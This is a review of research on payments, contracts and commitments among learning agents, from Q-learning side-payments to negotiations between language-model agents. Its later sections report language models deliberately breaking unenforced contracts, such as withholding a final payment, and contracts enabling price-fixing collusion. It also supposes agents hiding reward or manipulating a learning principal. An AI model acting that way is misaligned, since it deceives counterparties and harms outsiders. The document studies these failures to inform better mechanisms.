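Reward exists only inside the training program, and an agent doesn't own it as it might own credits or an hour of a repair crew's time. One agent can therefore pay another in reward only if the designer writes code that lowers the first agent's reward and raises the second's. This code makes utility transferable by construction and prevents the payer from defaulting. The designer can also settle the question of scale by choosing how much reward each agent gets for its goal. After training stops, the agents keep the habits they learned from the payments, whether or not the payments continue.

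### Calculating the payment from a formula

In Q-learning, a common training method, an agent keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation and corrects it after every step. Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013), in *Coco-Q*, adapted the method to games in which two agents can make binding agreements and pay each other over many steps. When joint action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s′*, the estimate for agent *i* moves towards

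*rᵢ* + *γ* × (agent *i*'s coco value in *s′*),

where *rᵢ* is the immediate reward, *γ* is a discount on later rewards, and the coco value is the threat-based division described in the last section. The agents take the joint action with the largest total and make the payment that gives each its coco value. Sodomka and colleagues proved that the estimates converge, and they compared the learned strategies with those of existing Q-learning methods on a set of examples.

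Because the agents bargain at every step, they can avoid some of the waste that threats cause. In the last section's example, agent 1 could spend 2 credits on a noisy machine and end with 2.5, leaving agent 2 with 3.5. Without the machine, they would end with 2 and 6. Applying the coco formula to the choice of whether to build it gives them 3.5 and 4.5. Agent 1 doesn't build the machine, so the agents keep the total of 8, but agent 2 pays 1.5 credits because of a threat that agent 1 hasn't yet prepared.

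The convergence proof matters because learning in such games is often unstable. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) notes that Nash-Q, a method that aims for a Nash equilibrium, converges only under very special conditions. The paper treats Coco-Q as the two-player case of a more general value and extends the approach to larger groups. In both versions, the designer chooses the formula that sets the payment, so the agents don't have to learn what to offer.

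### Gifts with no conditions attached

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) let the agents decide whether to pay each other. They used Harvest, a grid world where ten agents gain 1 unit of reward for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and an area with no apples left grows no more until the episode ends. Each agent can fire a beam that removes others from the game for 25 steps. Lupu and Precup added a second beam that splits a gift of 1 unit among all the agents it reaches.

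They compared agents without gifts to agents under three rules for funding them:

- Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses the unit that it gives.
- Under the fixed budget, each agent can give away 40 units per episode at no cost to itself.
- Under the replenishable budget, an agent earns 1 unit to give away for every two apples it collects.

Only zero-sum gifts prevented a collapse. In the other groups, agents depleted the apples and earned very little between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500 of training. The zero-sum group had a small dip and reached its best performance at about episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. The other groups eventually recovered, so zero-sum gifts affected the agents' learning speed more than their final performance.

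The gifts also worked in an unexpected way. Training forces agents to take some random actions, so they sometimes gave gifts by accident and lost reward. Lupu and Precup think that zero-sum agents learned to remove their neighbours partly to avoid these losses, and so had mastered the removal beam by the time they needed it to protect the apples. When the researchers disabled both beams and tested saved copies of the agents, every group eventually became greedy, but the zero-sum group did so more slowly. This suggests that gifts also encouraged some restraint.

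By the end of training, agents under all three rules had almost stopped giving. They could not tell one another apart, so they could not favour agents that had helped them. Gifts in Harvest therefore came with no conditions, unlike promised payments, and agents had no record of who owed whom.

Gifts can still help when agents avoid cooperating because it is risky. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), agents play Stag Hunt, where hunting together yields the most food but hunting alone brings a severe penalty. Agents often settle for foraging, but when they can give gifts, they compensate each other early in training, which makes hunting less risky, and they learn to hunt together. The paper also proves that zero-sum gifts add no new equilibria in which agents don't randomize their actions. Gifts can guide agents towards a good equilibrium that already exists,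 but they cannot make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

### Learning what to pay for

An agent may also fail to learn useful payments because their benefit arrives too late. If it rewards another agent for helping, the recipient changes its behaviour only after further training. Ordinary reinforcement learning evaluates an action by the rewards that follow within the same episode, so it may count the payment but not the benefit.

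Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, tackled this delay by making each agent predict how its payments would change the others' learning. Each agent has a policy, which chooses its actions, and a separate incentive function, which sets the reward it gives others for theirs. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and reward one another.
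2. Each recipient updates its policy to increase its own reward, including incentives.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to raise its own reward from the environment in the second episode, minus a charge for what it gave in the first.

Let *θⱼ* be the numbers that determine recipient *j*'s policy, and *ηᵢ* those that determine giver *i*'s incentives. The recipient's update is

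*θⱼ*′ = *θⱼ* + *β* × (the direction in which *j*'s total reward rises fastest),

where *β* is the step size. The giver then works out how its incentives affect its own reward through that update:

(effect of *ηᵢ* on *θⱼ*′) × (effect of *θⱼ*′ on *i*'s reward).

With several recipients, it adds up these products.

Suppose the recipient pulls a lever with probability *θ*. Pulling it lowers the recipient's own reward by 1 but opens a door, which is worth 10 to the giver, so the giver offers *η* for each pull. The recipient's expected reward is *θ*(*η* − 1), so with a step size of 0.1, its new probability is *θ* + 0.1(*η* − 1). Raising the offer by 1 therefore raises that probability by 0.1 and the giver's expected reward from the door by 1. If *θ* is 0.5, the higher offer adds only 0.5 to the expected payment in the first episode, so the giver raises the offer.

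The researchers tested a similar game, Escape Room, in which some agents must pull a lever so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. The largest possible total is 9 with two agents and 8 with three, two of which must pull the lever. Over 20 runs, the researchers' agents came close to both totals. Agents without incentives ended with negative totals. Agents that treated giving incentives as an ordinary action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs.

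In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent removes waste from a river, and removing waste earns no reward. When two agents with learned incentives played, one cleaned the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Over five runs, the pair collected far more apples than ordinary learners that could give rewards or agents designed to dislike inequality. Their results approached those of a central program trained to maximise the joint reward.

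This differs from a voluntary side-payment because recipients cannot refuse an incentive, and because the charge for giving one affects only the giver's incentive function, not the policy that selects its actions.

The method can also produce one-sided deals. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents with learned incentives came close to mutual cooperation, which gives a joint reward of −2. When the researchers paired one of them with an ordinary learner, the ordinary agent learned to cooperate and its partner learned to defect, for a joint reward near −3. A lone cooperator gets −3 and would get −2 by defecting too, so an incentive just above 1 is enough to make cooperating the better choice. The first agent in the public-good game behaved similarly when there were no limits on what it could promise.

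Agents can also become less accurate in what they pay for. When the researchers tested the collecting agent during training on Cleanup, it at first paid more for successful cleaning than for shots that missed the waste. After 40,000 episodes, it also paid for misses, probably because its partner had stopped missing and it no longer saw the difference. A new partner could have earned reward without cleaning anything.

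### Contracts that others can refuse

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) moved the agreement to the start of the game. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward according to the situation and the agents' actions, and that can include a payment for signing. If every other agent accepts, the contract changes everyone's rewards for the rest of the game. Otherwise, they play the original game.

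Their first example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. The contract makes a defector pay the other agent 1.5, so when only one defects, each ends with −1.5. Each agent now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so both cooperate and neither pays. Both prefer to sign because without the contract they would both defect and get −2.

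Their main theorem covers any game in which all agents can observe the full situation. If the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward. The set is rich enough if a contract can attach any transfer, up to the largest total reward an agent could gain or lose over the game, to each combination of situation and actions. A contract needs less detail if the next situation always reveals who broke from the plan.

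The theorem escapes the trouble with unlimited promises because only one agent can propose, and each of the others has a veto. This also determines who gets the gain. The proposer offers the others just enough to accept, so it ends with

*W* − (the sum of the other agents' payoffs without a contract),

where *W* is the largest possible total. If the flood agent proposed a contract for closing the floodgate, it would pay the traffic agent 3 credits, charge the hospital agent 1 and keep the entire gain of 5. The other two would end at 0. If the traffic agent proposed instead, it would keep all 5.

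Letting every agent propose contracts would spread that power, but the theorem would no longer hold. An agent could use an early contract to strengthen its position for refusing a later one, and the outcome may no longer be efficient. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers when fairness matters, though this may reduce the agents' total reward.

Their experiments used much simpler contracts than the theorem allows. In each environment, the researchers decided in advance what the payment was for, and the proposer chose only the rate of payment.

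| Environment | Who pays, and for what | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A defector pays the others | The number of agents |
| Public goods | An agent pays for each unit it doesn't invest | 1.2 |
| Harvest | An agent pays for eating an apple where few others grow | 10 |
| Cleanup | The others pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes | 0.2 |
| Emergency Merge | An ambulance pays cars for staying behind it, and cars ahead of it pay the ambulance | 100 |

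Emergency Merge is the closest to the floodgate problem. Slow cars block an ambulance that loses 100 units of reward for each step of delay, while each car loses only 1. A plan that maximises total reward is better for everyone only if the ambulance compensates the cars.

The researchers trained groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs for each setting. They compared contracts to separate training, to gifts, and to joint training, in which one program controls all the agents and maximises their total reward. They also developed a two-phase method called MOCA. For the first nine-tenths of training, the agents play under randomly chosen contracts, which teaches them what each contract is worth. The agents then learn which contracts to propose and accept.

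With contracts, agents reached the highest possible total reward in the prisoner's dilemma at all three group sizes. In Cleanup and Harvest, ordinary training with contracts did poorly as groups grew, but MOCA nearly always matched or beat joint training. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where the agents had enough room to stay out of each other's way and did best without a contract. In Emergency Merge, both forms of contract training did much better than separate training. In the public-goods game, ordinary contract training did better than MOCA in larger groups.

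Agents can outperform joint training and still miss the best outcome. In joint training, one program controls eight agents and has to search an enormous set of joint actions, so its result can fall well short of the maximum.

The narrow choice of contracts also made the search easier. In the public-goods game, each unit invested returns 1.2 units, shared equally among all the agents. With eight agents, an investor gets back 0.15 of each unit it invests and loses 0.85. Any charge above 0.85 per uninvested unit therefore makes full investment every agent's best choice. The allowed charges run from 0 to 1.2, so nearly 30% of them are high enough.

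MOCA also weakened the veto in large groups. While agents were learning which contracts to accept, only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer were consulted. If each agent independently accepts a contract with probability 0.8, two agents will both accept it 64% of the time, but all seven will accept it only 21% of the time. Sampling helped the agents explore contracts that unanimity would have blocked, so the experiments provide less evidence about holding out than one would expect from the formal veto.

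### How small the payments can be

A contract that depends on actions needs a rule for every relevant situation. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose a simpler agreement in which each agent commits in advance to share a fixed fraction of its future reward. They ask how much of its own reward each agent can keep if the action that maximises total reward is to be its best choice, whatever the others do.

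In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each agent keeps a fraction *s* of its reward and gives the rest to the other.

- If the other cooperates, cooperating brings 4 and defecting brings 5*s*, so *s* can be at most 0.8.
- If the other defects, cooperating brings 5(1 − *s*) and defecting brings 2, so *s* can be at most 0.6.

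Each agent must therefore share 40% of its reward. When both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each still ends with 4.

Larger groups may have to share far more. In the public-goods game, an agent that keeps a fraction *s* of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others gains 1.2/*n* − *s* from investing one more unit, where *n* is the number of agents. Two agents can each keep up to 60% without losing by investing, but eight can each keep only 15%, so their incentives have to depend mostly on one another's rewards.

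Willis and colleagues find that the share of reward agents must give away depends on how they affect one another, and that similar-looking games can require very different shares. Suppose eight agents stand in a ring, and each can spend 1 unit to give the next agent 3. If all agents share equally with everyone, each must give away more than 70% of its reward. If each shares only with the agent that helps it, slightly more than 25% is enough, regardless of the ring's size. The paper provides an algorithm for finding the arrangement that lets agents keep the most.

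Payments can also come from outside the group. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) train a separate program, the principal, to pay agents according to the outcomes it observes. The principal cannot see the agents' actions or require payments from them.

In one step of the example, the agent can take an action that costs it 0.8 and produces a good outcome 90% of the time, or a free action that does so 10% of the time. The good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal. The smallest payment that makes the costly action worthwhile for the agent is 1 unit for each good outcome. With this payment, the principal's expected gain rises from 0.16 to 0.50. The agent expects 0.9 in payments, which is 0.1 more than its cost. If the principal could see which action the agent took, it could pay 0.8 instead.

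To extend this to many steps, the algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best response to the current payments and finding the principal's best payments given that response. When the whole game is known and lasts *T* steps, Ivanov and colleagues prove that this reaches a subgame perfect equilibrium in at most *T* + 1 rounds. For larger games, neural networks estimate the values.

They tested the method with two agents that collect red and blue coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. Each agent gets five times as much reward for a coin of its own colour as for one of the other colour, so the total reward is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone. The principal tried to maximise the agents' total reward with as little payment as possible. The result came close to the predicted equilibrium, and a simpler hand-written payment scheme with the same subsidy led to a significantly lower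 total reward. This is a learned version of Monderer and Tennenholtz's problem, in which an outsider seeks the smallest payments that will produce a chosen outcome.

### Commitments to act instead of payments

More recent work also studies agents that commit to actions without transferring reward. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), agents propose joint commitments that restrict their later actions if all of them accept. According to *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026), tests of this approach focused on small games with a few possible actions.

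Benac and colleagues built much larger games. Ten agents take turns choosing a partner and proposing a deal, which the partner accepts or refuses. Each deal adds binding commitments that nobody can withdraw. Together, these commitments determine how far the group achieves 15 goals, which some agents may value and others may want to prevent. The agents know one another's preferences throughout and receive rewards only at the end.

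In one set of games with strongly opposed interests, the researchers compared two learning methods with three simple rules for judging a deal. Each score is the change in total reward compared with agents that act without negotiating, followed by its standard error.

| Method | Change in total reward |
|---|---|
| Judge each deal by its immediate effect | +7.6 ± 5.7 |
| Expect others to carry out credible threats | −1.0 ± 8.0 |
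| Expect good outcomes to happen anyway | −9.5 ± 12.8 |
| Reward-free exploration, then planning | −44.7 ± 26.6 |
| PPO, a standard learning method | −46.0 ± 26.4 |

The two learning methods had the lowest averages, but the errors are too large to say exactly how far they fell short. Both were general-purpose methods, so a learner designed for negotiation might do better. Christoffersen and colleagues had similar trouble with ordinary PPO in their harder environments until they changed the training procedure.

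The best simple rule also depended on the game. In five games based on documents from a climate-negotiation exercise, the rule of expecting others to carry out credible threats gave the largest improvement, about 27. When most goals were harmful and interests were strongly opposed, the same rule lowered the total by more than 180.

Negotiation can make the group worse off partly because two agents can agree on commitments that affect all ten, while the other eight have no veto and receive no compensation. The theorem that every mutually beneficial deal raises the total does not apply, because it requires a deal to leave everyone it affects better off.

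### Lies, defaults and self-made contracts

The payment experiments mostly take the measurements behind a payment from the simulator, which records who ate each apple in Harvest and who removed the waste in Cleanup. Agents with separate owners might have to report these figures themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma where each agent shares 40% of its reward, suppose one agent hides half of its reward and so gives away only 20%. If both cooperate, the dishonest agent ends with 4.8 and the honest one with 3.2. Mutual defection also becomes an equilibrium again, so the agents risk getting stuck there.

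An agent could mislead a learning principal through its behaviour alone. If it ignored small payments during training, the principal might learn to offer larger ones. Ivanov and colleagues tested their trained principal on agents whose workings it could not see, but those agents responded to its payments and did not try to influence what the principal learned. Extra payments can correct for small departures from the predicted behaviour, but they could also give a strategic agent a reason to depart further.

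Agents in these designs could not refuse to pay. Christoffersen and colleagues state that an accepted contract changes the rewards directly, so it cannot be broken. The experiments therefore do not show whether a collecting agent that could default would keep paying its cleaner once enough apples had grown.

The agents also had no say in what a contract could cover. Christoffersen and colleagues call this an obstacle to larger uses, because a designer cannot always see which behaviour causes the conflict. Letting agents write their own terms would create another problem, since an agent could propose payment for something it can produce with little effort or cause on purpose. In Cleanup, agents can remove waste but not add it. If they could add it, a contract that paid for each piece removed would reward an agent for polluting the river and cleaning it again.

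## Experiments with language-model agents

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read a game's rules in plain English and write a payment contract for it. Designers therefore don't have to fix in advance what agents may pay for, which they had to do in most of the reinforcement-learning experiments. The same model can also play under different rules without retraining, so researchers can keep the agents and the game constant and change only how the agents reach agreement.

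### Contracts compared with other mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, made this comparison with six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the others from the second half of 2025. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. The models played four games:

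- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect.
- In the public-goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and pays out equally.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players score that number. Otherwise, the player with the lower number scores that number plus 2, and the other scores it minus 2.
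- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

Cooperation gives the largest total payoff in every game, but self-interested reasoning leads players away from it. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, each player gains by naming a number just below the other's, and following this reasoning leads both to name 2. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public-goods game.

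A contract goes through four steps:

1. Each model proposes a whole number for each action. If the number is positive, a player that takes the action receives that many points from the others, who pay in equal shares. If it is negative, the player pays that many points to the others.
2. The models vote for every proposal they approve of. The proposal with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties.
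3. Each model decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if all of them sign.
4. The models choose their actions, and the software adds the payments to their scores.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the original payoffs are:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the contract sets a transfer of 0 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. A player that defects alone pays 2 to the other player, and if both defect, the payments cancel out.

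| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| First defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now each player's best choice whatever the other does, so both have a reason to sign. The charge on defectors in the reinforcement-learning experiments had the same effect.

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember earlier rounds. Under reputation, players meet new partners each round and see records of past play. Under mediation, players can let a program choose for them, knowing in advance how its choice depends on how many players use it. The models proposed and voted on mediators, as they did with contracts. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates.

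| Mechanism | Average score | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with records of partners' partners | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. With no mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that had often cooperated. With contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated reliably. But the simulation included only these six models, so it doesn't show how well contracts would work against a model built to exploit them.

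Theory alone would not predict such different scores. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediation, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium, as long as further rounds are likely enough for the mechanisms that rely on them. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that some mechanisms are easier for models to understand. A contract shows directly how the payoffs change, while a record of past games requires a model to work out what its partner will do next.

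He also cautions that the experiment compared particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. The vote may have helped contracts and mediation by giving the models one proposal to focus on. Reputation might have done better if the models had first agreed on which past actions counted as bad.

### Where the contracts failed

Some of the proposed contracts were too weak. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of proposals made cooperation a dominant choice, meaning that it was never worse than defecting and sometimes better. The rest came from Qwen and only made mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium. Defecting gains a player exactly 1 point whatever the other does, so a contract of this form can have that effect only if it offsets the gain exactly, which leaves both players indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Offsetting one more point would have made cooperation the better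 choice for both.

The trust game was harder. The second player gains 10 points by keeping the returns from a full investment, so a proposal must favor cooperating by at least 10 points to offset that gain. Claude's proposals supported cooperation 83% of the time, and the other models' proposals did so 50% to 67% of the time.

When players voted on proposals, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70–90% of the time in most games, though the trust game with contracts fell outside this range. Once a contract had won the vote, all players signed it at even higher rates. The models had more difficulty following through on mediation, where GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to use the mediator that had won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was best but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

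Contracts did little to help GPT-4o and Qwen in an additional game, Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already stable and gives each player 5 points. The two models averaged about 3.5 points with contracts, close to their results with no mechanism. Both averaged at least 4.3 with every other mechanism.

These games provide little evidence about domination. In all four main games, full cooperation gives every player the same payoff, which is higher than what they would get if everyone defected. No player has to accept a loss for the group to reach the best outcome, so none needs compensation. In the floodgate case, by contrast, the best action costs the traffic agent 3 credits.

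The form of the contracts would also have prevented compensation in a unanimous vote. Suppose a contract awarded 6 credits for voting to close the gate. If all three agents voted yes, each would receive 6 credits and pay 3 to each of the other two, so the payments would cancel out and the traffic agent would still lose 3 credits. To compensate an agent in this case, a contract has to name it as the recipient.

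### When one agent doesn't need the other

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested agents in unequal positions. Two players, red and blue, cross a board of 16 tiles, using up a chip of the tile's colour for each move. Each starts with 14 chips of its own colour and 2 green ones. A player scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip if it reaches its goal, and nothing otherwise.

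On 40 of the 80 boards, red can finish alone but blue needs at least one of red's chips. Red's shortest route takes 6 moves, so red can score 70 without blue's help. Suppose red gives blue the one chip it needs.

| Deal | Red's score | Blue's score |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 70 | 0 |
| Red gives a chip for nothing | 65 | 75 |
| Red swaps one chip for one of blue's | 70 | 70 |
| Red swaps one chip for two of blue's | 75 | 65 |

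An even swap gives red no reason to trade, because red gains only if blue gives more than the chip is worth. The six models tested, all from 2025, each played against a copy of itself on 40 boards. Without contracts, no model reached a result on any board that left both players better off than playing alone.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate contracts before moving. In one type of contract, each player agreed to pay for the other's moves onto certain tiles. Across all boards, this raised the average total score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the unequal boards, blue's average score was 68% higher than without a contract, while red's did not change significantly. In 49% of these contracts, both players agreed to pay for the same number of tiles, which suggests that the models often failed to account for red's stronger position.

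The other type was closer to a side-payment, because each player could promise the other up to 20 of its own points, to be paid if the player making the promise reached the goal. Blue could therefore give red a stake in its success. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player would receive any points. This may be fair, since red has to be paid for its chips. When red made a take-it-or-leave-it demand, it secured an average of 7.4 more points than it promised in return. If red gave up only one chip, it would end with 72.4 points and blue with 67.6, so blue would still keep most of the gain.

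Red might have done better if it had bargained harder. Each model played only against itself, so these results can't show how a strong model would treat a weak one. Most of the models also played each board only once under each type of contract.

### When one agent bargains better

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded real goods. Sixty-nine Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, told a Claude model what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents based on Claude then advertised items and negotiated for a week without consulting the employees. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

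The company secretly ran three more markets with the same people. Everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, in the real market and one of the others. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid about $2.45 less when buying. An item would therefore cost roughly $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus, a large difference in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People represented by Opus also made about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku.

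The people who had Haiku as their agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

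These were ordinary sales rather than payments for consent to a joint action, but the same difference in skill could affect a floodgate deal. A weak traffic agent might accept 3.2 credits where a stronger one would have obtained 6. The weak agent's owner would see a small profit and might never learn that a better deal was possible.

A more capable model can get a smaller share than a less capable one. In CoopEval's public-goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects. Qwen, a much cheaper model, averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets when everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Its average varied widely between repetitions, so a few very bad games may explain much of the loss. The group's average score doesn't show such losses because payments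 between players cancel out.

Simulated markets let researchers study these effects on a larger scale. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes Microsoft's open-source simulation, in which customers' agents search for businesses, negotiate with the businesses' agents and make payments. The simulation is meant to measure how much users benefit from such markets and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias.

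### Bad deals and broken promises

An agent's right to refuse a deal protects it only if it can tell what the deal is worth. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, all recent models in August 2026. One agent played a caterer and the other a customer, and they negotiated a contract for 11 weeks of deliveries and payments, during which ingredient prices could change and food could spoil.

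The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts were not expected to benefit both sides, even if both kept to them. The problem was worst under high uncertainty. In one such setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that were mutually beneficial on average. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them found mutually beneficial contracts even in that setting. The models also rarely included terms for problems such as missed deliveries unless the researchers prompted them to.

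Sajja and colleagues then tested whether the models would carry out contracts that nobody enforced. They paired each model with a program that kept its side of the contract for as long as the model did. The models broke the contract in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. As a customer, it typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods, and ended with about 6% more than a program that complied. Claude Opus 5 broke the contract in 42% of its games as a caterer. In one, it stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients.

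The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so the difficulty of the contracts doesn't explain this behaviour. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classified 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of the caterers'.

The researchers originally told the models only to maximise their own gain. When they told the models not to break contracts first, or that the two sides would deal with each other again, the breach rate fell to between 3% and 13%. The models also earned less, and as caterers they earned much less than the complying program, so an owner who wants the highest profit has a reason to leave such instructions out. Sajja and colleagues conclude that agents will need real institutional incentives to keep their contracts reliably.

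### What makes a promise binding

The most direct way to ensure payment is for the platform to make it. In CoopEval, the software changed the scores as soon as the players had acted, so a player that had signed the agreement couldn't refuse to pay. In the board game, when players only promised to cover each other's moves, they failed to do so 32% of the time on average. The failure rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for the smaller Qwen model. Not every failure was deliberate, because some players had run out of chips.

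Tile contracts written in computer code transferred the chips automatically, and a player that couldn't supply a promised chip immediately scored zero. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both players reached their goals 79% of the time with these contracts and 61% of the time without any contract.

Contracts in ordinary language did worse, at 46%. A separate model read the negotiation and decided whether it covered each move, and Wyse and colleagues found that this judge was highly accurate. But the contracts usually covered too few tiles, and players who had them made fewer of the extra trades they needed, often citing the contract as a reason not to trade.

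A platform can make a payment automatically only if it holds the money and can observe whether the payment is due. Escrow meets the first condition. If the customer deposits the last catering payment before the food arrives, it can no longer keep both the food and the payment, but the caterer could still stop delivering.

Suppose the last delivery would cost the caterer 30 credits and earn it 20. The caterer would save 10 credits by stopping, so it would have a reason to continue if stopping meant forfeiting a deposit of more than 10. But a deposit ties up money, and a caterer with little to spare might be unable to offer one.

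A third approach is to make the agent's owner liable for the damage. If the last delivery is worth 40 credits to a customer who would pay 20 for it, the damages for not delivering are 20, and the caterer would deliver. If the food were worth only 25, the damages would be 5, and the caterer would do better to stop and pay them. That would also be efficient, because the food would cost more to provide than it was worth. The threat of losing a deposit of more than 10 credits would have made the caterer deliver in both cases.

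Liability can cover promises that software can't check, such as a promise to provide good food, but someone must be able to identify the agent's owner and judge the claim. Punishing only the agent may achieve little. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can create and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. The employees in Project Deal honoured the bargains their agents had made, but they were colleagues who had volunteered and would see one another again. Anthropic says that policy and legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet".

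### Agreements at other people's expense

Binding contracts can also help agents cooperate against outsiders, as in CoopEval's traveler's dilemma. In the game's story, two sellers each name a price, and full cooperation means that both charge the maximum of 5. With no mechanism, competition kept the players' average payoff at about 2.2. Contracts raised it to 4.1, and it reached 5 after simulated selection. The scoring counts this as a success, although customers would probably consider it price-fixing.

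The models were given only numbers and payoffs, so they did not knowingly fix prices. The result still shows that a mechanism can't distinguish useful cooperation from collusion if it counts only the players' payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation may be undesirable when the agents disregard other people's interests, and Tewolde says that evaluations need to cover who benefits and who loses.

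Requiring a unanimous vote doesn't protect people who have no vote. In the floodgate case, all three agents could profit from a plan that sends the water into a district none of them represents. The city could rule out such plans with a floor, or give the district its own agent. Either way, the city would have to identify who might be harmed before the agents start negotiating.

Tewolde proposes "mechanism cards", modelled on the documents that AI companies publish about their models, to help designers choose between mechanisms. A card would describe the infrastructure a mechanism needs, its formal model and guarantees, the version that researchers tested, its performance and any safety failures. The city would learn from a useful card for the contracts in CoopEval that the software must observe every action and control every payment. It would also learn that the theoretical guarantee covers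 only outcomes that every player already prefers to some equilibrium of the original game, so closing the floodgate isn't covered unless somebody pays the traffic agent.
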